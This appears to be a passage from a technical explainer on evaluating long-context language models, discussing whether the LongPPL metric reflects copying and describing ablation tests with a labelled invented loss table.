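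To test whether LongPPL merely measures repetition, Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity on repeated phrases of at least three words. This perplexity predicted benchmark scores much less well than LongPPL did (see the table of correlations). But the test leaves out single names and includes phrases whose earlier copy is nearby, so LongPPL could still depend heavily on copying from far back in the text.

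Results from Qiao and colleagues suggest that LongPPL can fall without the model getting much better at combining facts. As their largest model trained on more long inputs, its score on a RULER task with several simultaneous lookups rose from 18.8 to 45.0, but its score on variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments through the text, stayed near the bottom of the scale. A larger model might have improved on both.

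An evaluator can distinguish the three by changing the distant text in different ways. They can test for copying by replacing every distant mention of a name with another name and checking whether the model now predicts the new one. They can estimate the benefit of topic and style by replacing the distant text with part of another report on the same subject. This keeps the general vocabulary but removes most of the specific facts.

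Testing whether a model combines two facts requires removing each fact separately and then both together. The following invented losses are for the year in which the programme ends.

| | Duration visible | Duration removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start date visible | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Start date removed | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The start date alone lowers the loss by 0.2 nats and the duration alone by 0.3, but together they lower it by 3.0, which is 2.5 nats more than the sum of their separate effects. If one sentence in the report had stated the end date, restoring that sentence alone would have produced nearly the whole gain.
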